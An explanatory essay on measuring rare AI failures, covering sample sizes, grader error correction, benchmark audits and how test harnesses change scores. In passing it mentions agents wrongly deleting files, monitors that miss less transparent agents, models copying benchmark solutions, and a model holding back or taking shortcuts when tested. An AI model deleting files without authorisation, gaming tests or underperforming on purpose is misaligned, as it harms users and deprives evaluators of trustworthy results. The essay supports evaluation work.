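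The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, known as 80% power. With accuracies of 0.90 and 0.91, the term in square brackets is 0.1719 and the difference squared is 0.0001, so each model must be tested on about 13,500 items. With 1,000 items each, the test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, larger gaps take far fewer items to detect. About 430 items per model are enough to tell 90% from 95%. Giving both models the same items also reduces the number needed, since only the items on which they disagree provide evidence about which is better. If the first model alone is right on 2% of items and the second alone on 3%, about 3,900 shared items are enough. The reduction is smaller if the models disagree more often.

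When the number of tests is very large, the precision of a measured failure rate depends more on the number of failures than on the number of tests. The relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so getting it down to about 10% takes around 100 failures. If one run in 100,000 fails, observing 100 failures takes about 10 million runs.

### The argument from aircraft software

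Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before it arose with language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so the expected wait for a single failure when testing one copy is 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait is still 114 years, and ten copies was already a lot for the expensive systems they had in mind.

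They also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 with one bug removed and less than 0.001 with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement once 23 bugs were gone, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, because the common bugs show up early and the rare ones are left. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports similar diminishing returns in a command-and-control system, where making the average time between failures 3.7 times as long took nearly 12 times as much testing. A fix can also introduce a new bug, so failure-free tests from before the fix do not fully count as evidence for the repaired program.

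Littlewood and Strigini put the main argument in Bayesian terms. If an observer starts in almost complete ignorance and sees a program run for t hours without failing, she should give it an even chance of running for another t. To give it even odds of lasting a billion hours, she would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours without failure. In another example, an observer gives a program even odds of lasting a million hours after seeing only 1,000 hours without failure. To do so, she has to start with a credence of about 0.46 that it will last that long. The test raises this to 0.5, so she had nearly all of her final confidence before the test began.

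The conclusion doesn't transfer unchanged to AI models. Butler and Finelli also calculated that 16 days of testing could show that a system meets the same standard, if it gets one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Testing time depends on how many inputs a system must handle correctly and how long each one takes. Developers can run thousands of identical copies of a language model at once. With 10,000 copies, three million one-hour runs would take less than two weeks. At a dollar a run, they would cost $3 million, so a large company may be able to afford to establish a limit of one in a million. A limit of one in a billion would cost $3 billion.

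Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their earlier argument and thought its basic message still held, but they objected to readers who had taken a fixed numerical limit from it. How much anyone can show depends on the system and on how much testing they can pay for. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the judge of right and wrong outputs could be trusted. A grader that misses half of all failures will go on missing them however many runs the tester adds.

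### Starting from prior knowledge

The usual reply to the argument is that engineers know how they designed a system and what its backup mechanisms do before testing begins, and that this knowledge might replace some of the testing. But it is hard to use that knowledge without assuming the conclusion.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, tried this for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a car must drive about 275 million miles without a fatal event to show, at the 95% level, that it is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues instead use conservative Bayesian inference, which asks the assessor for a single prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Many complete priors are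 consistent with that belief, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result after the test. The car then needs 69 million miles without a fatal event if the prior confidence is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%, which is considerably more than the 275 million needed without a prior.

The likelihood ratio explains all three figures. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the assessor's credence sits just above the human fatality rate, where it is hardest to detect. Her prior odds are then 9 to 1, and she needs 19 to 1 to be 95% confident, so the clean miles have to provide a ratio of about 2.1. If she starts at 1 to 9, they have to provide a ratio of 171. Starting from even odds, she would need about 273 million miles, almost the same as without a prior. If she were already 95% confident that the car met the stricter goal, she would need no miles.

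As that last case shows, much depends on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from simulations, or from simple backup systems that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They accept that nobody can yet prove the design of the machine-learning components correct. For the file-handling agent, a permission system that blocks deletions is a better source of prior confidence than a general impression that the model is careful. Littlewood and Strigini had already insisted that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation, and they doubted that a company's record of good development practice usually provided one.

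Even a sound prior can reduce the testing needed only so far. Cutting 275 million miles to 69 million, a factor of four, may make a test practical but won't make up a shortfall of several orders of magnitude. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the goal the assessor had confidence in, however many clean miles follow. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also says that fairly high prior confidence could bring the testing down to a feasible level, but that each new software version still needs some road testing. AI companies change their models often, so they would have to repeat at least some of the testing each time.

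### Testing where failures are likely

A tester can also save runs through importance sampling, which means concentrating on situations where failures are likely and then correcting the estimate for how rare those situations are in ordinary use. Suppose that 1% of an agent's sessions involve setting up a temporary directory, and that the agent wrongly deletes files in 1% of those sessions and never in any others. Its true failure rate is one in 10,000. A tester who runs 10,000 ordinary sessions will see one failure on average, but more than a third of the time she will see none.

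Now suppose she draws 5,000 of her 10,000 runs from sessions with temporary directories and gets about 50 failures. These sessions make up 50% of her test but only 1% of real use, so she counts each failure as one fiftieth of a failure. Fifty of those add up to one failure in 10,000 runs, which is the right rate. The estimate is also much more precise, because it comes from 50 observed failures instead of one. With ordinary sampling she would have needed about 500,000 runs to see as many.

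In general, the tester draws each input from a distribution Q she chooses instead of the distribution P she wants to know about. She gives each failure a weight of P/Q, the input's probability under P divided by its probability under Q, and divides the total weight by the number of runs. The result is right on average if every input that can fail has some chance of being drawn.

That condition is not enough to make any one estimate trustworthy. Suppose the agent also deletes files in one in 10,000 of its other sessions, so that its true failure rate is about twice what the tester thinks. Her 5,000 runs outside the risky category have about a 61% chance of missing all of these failures. If they do, she will report about half the true rate, with a misleadingly small margin of error. Importance sampling therefore adds the assumption that most failures occur where the tester has chosen to look.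 She also has to know how common the risky sessions are in real use. If they make up 2% of sessions rather than the 1% she assumed, her estimate will again be half the true rate.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that some language model failures do cluster this way. They took school mathematics problems of a kind that models now solve almost perfectly, and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They tested three fairly small models, taking a majority vote over several answers to each problem so that only persistent errors counted. On a problem about juggling, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On another problem, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

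These weak spots would have been hard to guess in advance, so Kim and colleagues search for them with the cross-entropy method. It first draws all versions of a problem equally often. It then checks which names and numbers appear in the failures, draws those more often in the next round, and repeats this ten times. At the end, they mix some uniform draws back in so that every version can still be drawn, and use the weights described above to estimate the overall failure rate.

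The largest saving, for one model on one problem, was 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling needed for equally narrow intervals. For every other combination of model and problem, the saving was less than a factor of 18, and there was almost none where failures were common and scattered. The comparisons also relied on a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers per version, which Kim and colleagues reused because fresh answers would have cost too much.

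The method separated models that would have looked equal on ordinary scores. All three answered one problem correctly more than 99.9% of the time, but gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of its versions and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%. Ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 runs per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000, and these measured failure rates are well above that. The paper gets below one in 100,000 only where a model had no failures in a million runs, and there it uses the ordinary upper bound for zero failures. That bound is 0.00053%, somewhat higher than 3/n would give, because Kim and colleagues use a two-sided 99% interval. Their search procedure can't help in such cases because it adjusts only in response to failures, so a round without any leaves it unchanged.

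### Reaching the tail in steps

If the worst behaviour is too rare to turn up in tests, a tester can sometimes approach it through milder versions. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, did this for extremely long answers that waste computing power. Their method needs no access to a model's inner workings, so they could apply it to commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

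For Sonnet at a medium reasoning setting, they estimated the probability of an answer of at least 6,000 tokens (fragments of text). They began with 1,000 random prompts, and the longest tenth of the answers had at least 492 tokens. They then made small changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping only changes that still produced at least 492 tokens, until they had 1,000 new prompts. The longest tenth of the new answers had at least 1,022 tokens. Another round raised the threshold to 2,243, and 23.3% of the answers in the set built from there reached 6,000. Multiplying the steps gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 0.02%. The procedure took 3,700 queries. If the estimate is right, the same number of ordinary queries would have produced less than one such answer on average.

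GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached the 20,000-token limit on about 1.3% of prompts. In nearly all of those cases, hidden reasoning used every token, so the user would have seen no text.

These rates apply only to the study's artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues say they do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They generated the prompts by picking random points in the space that a smaller model uses to represent words and converting each point into the nearest fragments of text. Sonnet's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. When the researchers tested open models using a different small model to generate the prompts, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. The method agreed well with ordinary sampling in the four cases they checked, but they do not claim it is accurate for much rarer events.

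The approach also needs a scale on which ordinary behaviour gradually becomes the bad kind. Answer length provides one, but wrongful deletion doesn't because an agent either deletes the file or leaves it alone. A tester could try to build a scale from near misses, such as listing a folder's contents, then drafting a delete command, then asking for permission to run it. But these near misses won't help predict the worst deletions if those come from an agent that skips the earlier stages.

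## Measurement error: faulty test items and unreliable graders

The sample sizes above assume that the grader is right about every run. In practice, graders miss failures and flag acceptable runs, and some test items are so badly made that a correct answer fails. Adding runs gives a more precise estimate of how often the grader reports a failure, but it doesn't make the grader's verdicts more accurate.

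### Random and systematic error

Random error pushes results up about as often as it pushes them down. Suppose a grader marks essays out of ten and is a point too generous on some and a point too harsh on just as many. Its average over 1,000 essays will be close to the correct average. A grader that is a point too generous on every essay has a systematic error, and its average will be a point too high whether it marks ten essays or ten million.

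With yes-or-no verdicts, mistakes that look random can add up to a systematic error. Suppose a grader gets 1% of its verdicts wrong, whether or not the run was a failure, and the agent really fails in 0.1% of runs. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are failures, and the grader flags 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 acceptable runs. These false flags far outnumber the one missed failure because most runs are acceptable, so the two kinds of mistake don't cancel out. The measured failure rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the true one, and more runs would only make the estimate of that wrong rate more precise.

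### From flags to failures

Let p be the true failure rate. The detection rate s is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of acceptable runs that it wrongly flags. Real failures make up a share p of all runs, and the grader flags a share s of those, which gives ps. Acceptable runs make up the other 1 − p, and the grader flags a share f of those, which gives (1 − p)f. The observed flag rate q is the sum:

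q = ps + (1 − p)f

This is the same as q = f + p(s − f), so the true failure rate is

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the first equation the classical misclassification relationship. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the solution in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The solution requires s to be greater than f, because a grader that flags failures no more often than acceptable runs provides no information about the failure rate.

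Suppose the grader flags 1.5% of an agent's runs. The tester knows that the grader flags 90% of real failures (s), but knows only that it wrongly flags between 0.5% and 1.5% of successful runs (f). If f is 0.5%, the true failure rate is (1.5 − 0.5)/(90 − 0.5), or about 1.1%. If f is 1.5%, the true failure rate is zero. In a test of 1,000 runs, the same 15 flags could therefore be about ten real failures and five false alarms, or 15 false alarms.

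More runs narrow the range of possible failure rates only up to a point. With 15 flags in 1,000 runs, the 95% interval for the flag rate is about 0.8% to 2.5%, so the true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.2%. With 15,000 flags in a million runs, the tester knows the flag rate almost exactly, and the range for the failure rate shrinks to between zero and 1.1%. Adding more runs won't shrink it further, because the remaining uncertainty is about f.

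Uncertainty about the detection rate matters much less in this example. If f is 0.5% and s is anywhere from 80% to 100%, the true failure rate is between 1.0% and 1.3%. When failures are rare and the grader flags some cases, the false-alarm rate is usually more important to measure precisely than the detection rate.

The raw flag rate can overstate or understate the true failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the failure rate at which the two kinds of mistake balance, which is p = f/(f + 1 − s) in the notation used here. For a grader with a 90% detection rate and a 0.5% false-alarm rate, this is about 4.8%. That grader's raw flag rate is too high for agents that fail less often than this and too low for agents that fail more often.

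### No flags from a weak grader

The grader flagged no failures in 1,000 runs of the file-handling agent from the earlier sections. With a perfect grader and independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the agent's failure rate is 3/n, or 0.3%. If the grader catches only half of real failures, 0.3% is the limit on the rate of detected failures, and the limit on the actual failure rate is twice as high, 0.6%. A perfect grader would give the same limit after 500 runs with no flags. If the grader catches only 10% of real failures, the limit rises to 3%.

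More runs help here if the grader has an even chance of catching each failure. Another 1,000 clean runs would bring the limit back down to 0.3%. But "catches half of failures" can also mean that the grader always catches one kind of failure and never another. For example, it may search the agent's commands for the usual delete instruction and overlook a script that replaces files with empty ones. If all of this agent's failures are of the overlooked kind, the grader will catch none of them, and even a million clean runs would provide no evidence about how often they occur. The measured detection rate depends on the mix of failures used to check the grader, and a new agent may have a different mix.

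### Checking the grader against trusted labels

The tester can calibrate the grader, that is, estimate s and f, by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels, usually from human experts, on a set of runs. Lee and colleagues simulated a model grader that accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. At all but a few of those levels, the usual 95% interval, calculated from the raw score, almost never contained the true accuracy. An interval that was based on the corrected score and allowed for uncertainty about the grader contained it about 95% of the time.

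Once the number of test items is very large, the width of the corrected interval depends only on the number of labels. For the same grader and a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues find that narrowing the interval to under ten percentage points takes about 200 labels. An interval of that width may be adequate for a capability score, but it is too wide for a claim about failures in 1% of runs.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct verdicts on 65,704 pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had judged whether the material in each pair, taken from different reviewers of the same scientific paper, was similar. In the labelled set, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of the 94 others. That is a false-alarm rate of 3.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.7% to 9%. If the true rate were 9%, the correction would reduce a raw similarity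 rate of 9% to zero. The study's intervals account for this uncertainty, but they assume that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs, which the study lists as a limitation.

When failures are rare, a tester needs fewer labels if she chooses which runs to check. In the earlier example with 15,000 flags in a million runs, she could have experts read 400 of the flagged runs. If about two thirds are real failures, then the grader caught real failures in about 1% of all runs, and dividing by its 90% detection rate gives a true failure rate between 1.0% and 1.2%. If the experts had instead read 400 runs chosen at random, they would have found about four failures, far too few for a precise estimate.

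Experts can't find the failures that the grader missed by reading only flagged runs. With a detection rate of 90%, they would have to read about 900 unflagged runs to find one missed failure. It takes less work to measure s by planting known failures and counting how many the grader catches, as OpenAI did with synthetic tests of its monitor for coding agents. The labelled set can contain a much higher share of failures than real use does, because s is calculated only from failures and f only from non-failures. But planted failures may be easier to spot than natural ones, in which case the measured detection rate will be too high.

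Correcting for a poor grader's errors may not give a more precise failure rate than ignoring the grader. If experts label 200 runs, for example, the tester could take the failure rate straight from their labels. Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a grader must be for the corrected rate to be more precise than this. Even with unlimited verdicts, a grader that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right at least 85% of the time, and more often if the true rate is far from 50%. None of the seven model graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

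The labels can also be wrong. Lee and colleagues treat human judgement as the truth and assume that some procedure has resolved any disagreement. When failures are rare, even a low rate of expert error distorts the result. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are real failures, and the grader catches 90. The expert labels all 100 correctly but also labels about 50 of the acceptable runs (0.5%) as failures. The grader now seems to have caught 90 of 150 failures, a detection rate of 60% instead of 90%. If the expert and the grader tend to make the same mistakes, the grader will look better than it is.

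Using several independent reviewers can reduce this problem, as can checking the outcome directly where such a check exists. A program that compares the contents of a disk before and after a run will hardly ever be wrong about whether a file is gone. But deciding whether the user had authorised the deletion takes judgement, and people may disagree about what should count as a failure.

### Audits of three benchmarks

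Faulty test items have the same effect as a faulty grader. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a program that accurately compares answers with the key will mark correct answers wrong every time. Three audits in 2026 found such faults in benchmarks that developers had been using to measure progress.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems taken from real bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model sees the bug report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fixed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI made this version in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removing the bad ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team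 rechecked any flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't mention. The tests for one problem covered three faults, but its description mentioned only one, in a mathematical function.

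OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed, so the 59% fault rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The 82 or so flawed problems are about 16% of the full 500. If nobody could solve them without guessing, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. The audit was also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because a problem whose tests accept incomplete fixes looks easy and would probably have been among the 362 that OpenAI left out.

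GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a parameter that the hidden tests required but the problem didn't explicitly ask for, along with the software version that introduced it. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems, which suggests that the models had been trained on those problems. Faulty tests therefore lowered scores and also gave an advantage to models that had been trained on the answers.

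OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the 731. The biggest difference was over tests that accept incomplete work. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. Neither group looked closely at the 445 tasks that had passed the filter.

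*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since a task with lenient tests is broken in OpenAI's sense but still solvable. The three figures suggest that the share of faulty items is uncertain by ten points or more, even after a careful review.

The top score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, but only 66% to 73% of the tasks were sound, so the best model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7% of the benchmark. Lenient tests would explain some of these passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

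Faulty test items can reverse a ranking. Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and reject every honest solution. Model A solves 90% of the sound tasks and scores 63%. Model B solves only 80% of them, which earns it 56%, but it has also memorised the expected answers to a third of the broken tasks. This adds ten points, so B scores 66% and ranks above A.

The third audit concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted all 350 of the original problems. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Human reviewers then went through the set, and Epoch released the corrected version on 12 June. It had corrected 135 problems and removed 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*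 puts the share of problems with errors at 42%.

### A finding about the classifier

Some evaluations sort failures by cause as well as counting them, which makes the grader's job harder. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) tried to measure one cause, "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models attempted school mathematics problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 usable records. Claude Sonnet 5 inspected each record for evidence of several kinds of failure, and collapse was the kind it found most often in every model.

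This turned out to be "mostly a result about the classifier". Half of the failures showed evidence of more than one kind, nearly always collapse together with "drift", in which a late error spreads through the rest of the solution. The classifier checked for the kinds in a fixed order, starting with collapse, and labelled each failure with the first match. When Beesetty had it check for drift first, drift became the most common kind in eleven of the twelve models. Across the six orders that could make a difference, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. Testing ten times as many problems would have made the figure for each order more precise, but would not have shown which order to use.

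Beesetty also asked native speakers of all eleven languages to judge 179 of the records. The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. The speakers and the inspector agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.93. They agreed barely more than chance would produce on whether a wrong answer involved collapse, with a kappa of 0.09. A second group of native speakers then judged the same wrong answers, and the two groups agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66 on the cases where both gave a definite verdict. This suggests that the category is not too vague for people to apply.

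The inspector's original prompt was mainly at fault. It told the inspector to look for evidence of every kind of failure, and it defined collapse slightly more broadly than the speakers' instructions did. When the same model was given the speakers' exact instructions, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same records. A grader's error rates therefore depend on both its prompt and its model, and it should be recalibrated when either changes.

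The disagreements also exposed a fault in the test items. In one pair of problems, the Bengali and Chinese translations left out that a character's puppies had spots. The answer key gave 89%, but the translated text supported 11%, and all twelve models scored zero on those problems in both languages. The inspector attributed these failures to the models' reasoning. It reported collapse 1.81 times as often as the native speakers did over the whole sample, but only 1.17 times as often after excluding the round of problems that included the bad translations.

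The study is small. Its problems come from eight templates, and its only author also served as the reviewer for one language. Beesetty hypothesizes that other failure categories have the same weakness. Anyone who assigns labels in a fixed order can easily check for it by rerunning the classification in another order.

### When errors cancel in comparisons

People who rely on benchmarks often argue that, even if the scores are imperfect, the errors cancel when models are compared. The formula shows when this holds. If the grader has the same s and f for models A and B, subtracting one equation from the other gives

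q_A − q_B = (s − f)(p_A − p_B).

The false-alarm rate no longer adds anything to the difference. As long as s is greater than f, the model with the higher true failure rate also has the higher expected flag rate. The gap in expected flag rates is smaller than the gap in true failure rates, so detecting it takes more runs, and adding runs is the right remedy.

Even then, the errors cancel only in the difference between the two agents' measured failure rates, and they still distort the ratio. Suppose one agent fails in 1% of runs and another in 0.5%, and for both agents the grader detects 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of successful runs. It flags about 1.4% of the first agent's runs and 0.95% of the second's. The second agent therefore appears to fail about two thirds as often as the first, when it actually fails half as often.

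The errors in FrontierMath seem to have mostly cancelled out in comparisons between models. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcements, the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. That makes sense if a wrong answer key marks every model's correct answer wrong, but the errors wouldn't cancel out if some of the models had learned the key.

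If a grader's error rates differ between models, the comparison can go wrong even when the models are equally good. Suppose two agents each wrongly delete files in 1% of runs, but one of them, like GPT-5.6 Sol, describes its plans more openly. A monitor catches 90% of the open agent's deletions and 60% of the other's, with no false alarms. It therefore flags 0.9% of the open agent's runs and 0.6% of the other's, so the less open agent looks a third safer. With 100 runs each, nobody would notice a difference. With about 13,000 runs each, the false difference has an 80% chance of being statistically significant on a standard test, and the chance keeps rising with more runs.

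*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data, from a comparison of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher, but two model graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, both put Qwen ahead by about 12 points, with intervals that excluded a tie. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, s − f was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

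Fiedler then tried several corrections. The table gives each estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points.

| Method | Graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Formula, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Formula, separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
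| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using one set of error rates for both models made the result much worse. The formula divides by s − f, so when s − f is small it magnifies any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates. With separate error rates, the formula no longer gave a wrong answer with narrow intervals, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it using the grader's verdicts, giving them less weight when the grader is poor. It got the direction of the lead right but estimated its size as about three times too large.

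Lee and colleagues showed that the formula still works when the labelled set and the test set have different failure rates, provided that the grader's verdicts depend only on whether the answer is correct. If that condition always held, researchers could calibrate a grader once and use it for every new model. It clearly failed in Fiedler's biology test. On mathematics questions, the true gap between the two models was only 0.3 points, and the usual checks found no clear difference in how well the graders judged them. The raw verdicts still put Gemma about four points behind, and the shared correction widened the gap to between six and nine points.

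Fiedler recommends labelling some answers from each model and reporting s − f for each model, along with the difference between the two values. This brings back much of the labelling work that model graders were meant to avoid. A developer that releases a new version every few weeks would need new labels each time, since the new version may phrase its answers differently or fail in ways the grader has never been checked on.

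## Auxiliary assumptions: what a test result counts against

When a tester draws a conclusion about a model, she relies on auxiliary assumptions about the grader's error rates, the prompt, the tools and the rest of the set-up. If the model does surprisingly badly or well, a mistake in any of these assumptions could be the reason, and the score alone doesn't show which.

### Testing in groups

Duhem argued that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. A hypothesis H yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, such as those about the instruments and the surroundings. If the prediction fails, then H or at least one of the assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

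The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two planets. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit.

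Duhem concluded that no single experiment can decide between two theories. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault's experiment favoured the wave theory. Duhem argued that it had refuted the particle theory only in combination with everything else Newton's followers assumed, and that physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with the result if they had cared enough to do so.

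The usual reply is that scientists can test the auxiliary assumptions separately. An eighth planet would be visible at a particular place in the sky, so astronomers could look for it without first settling whether Newton was right. Duhem could answer that looking through a telescope involves assumptions too, but those may be much less doubtful than the one in question, and there are other ways to check them. Duhem's logical point still holds, but people can often find the fault anyway.

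### What a failed test assumes

Suppose a model fails a test of whether it can fix a certain kind of software bug. The tester expected a capable model to pass because she assumed that the prompt was clear, that the tools worked and that the output limit (the most text the model may produce) left room for an answer. She also assumed that the scoring rule accepted every correct fix and that the model tried to fix the bug, rather than refusing, looking for a shortcut or holding back because it was being tested. These five assumptions and the claim that the model has the ability can be true or false in 64 combinations, and the failure rules out only the one in which all six are true.

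Credences give more guidance than logic does. Suppose the tester has a credence of 0.9 that the model has the ability and, independently, 0.95 that the set-up is sound. For simplicity, suppose also that the model passes if both are true and fails otherwise. After a failure, her credence drops to 0.31 in the ability and 0.66 in the set-up, so she mainly blames the model. A colleague who has seen the model solve harder problems starts with a credence of 0.99 in the ability and the same 0.95 in the set-up. After the same failure, his credence is 0.83 in the ability and 0.16 in the set-up, so he mainly blames the set-up.

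A hundred more failures in the same set-up wouldn't change either person's mind, because both explanations predict them with certainty. To make progress, someone has to change the set-up and keep the model the same.

### One model in two harnesses

OpenAI was in the colleague's position in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a model plays puzzle games compared with people. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed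 175,000 characters, the harness also began dropping the oldest moves.

OpenAI kept the same model but changed the harness to retain the model's reasoning and summarise long histories instead of cutting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. This is how the reply to Duhem should work, but OpenAI gave scores only for the two changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

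ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores, which come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is still large with both at the maximum, 62.7% against 98.6%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness.

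More runs would make each of these scores more precise, but choosing between them requires deciding what the score is for. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through that interface. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer would use. ARC Prize decided to report both scores with clear labels.

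The labels matter because readers can easily mistake a gap between harnesses for progress between models. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, a much smaller but still large improvement.

### Answers that ran out of room

*Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (Yang and Hou, 2026) examined what happens when a model reaches its output limit before answering. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models and two DeepSeek models were each given 150 mathematics problems, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Of the 450 Qwen outputs, 49 reached the limit without a final answer, compared with 5 of the 300 DeepSeek outputs. On 150 multiple-choice questions, none of the same models' 750 outputs reached the limit.

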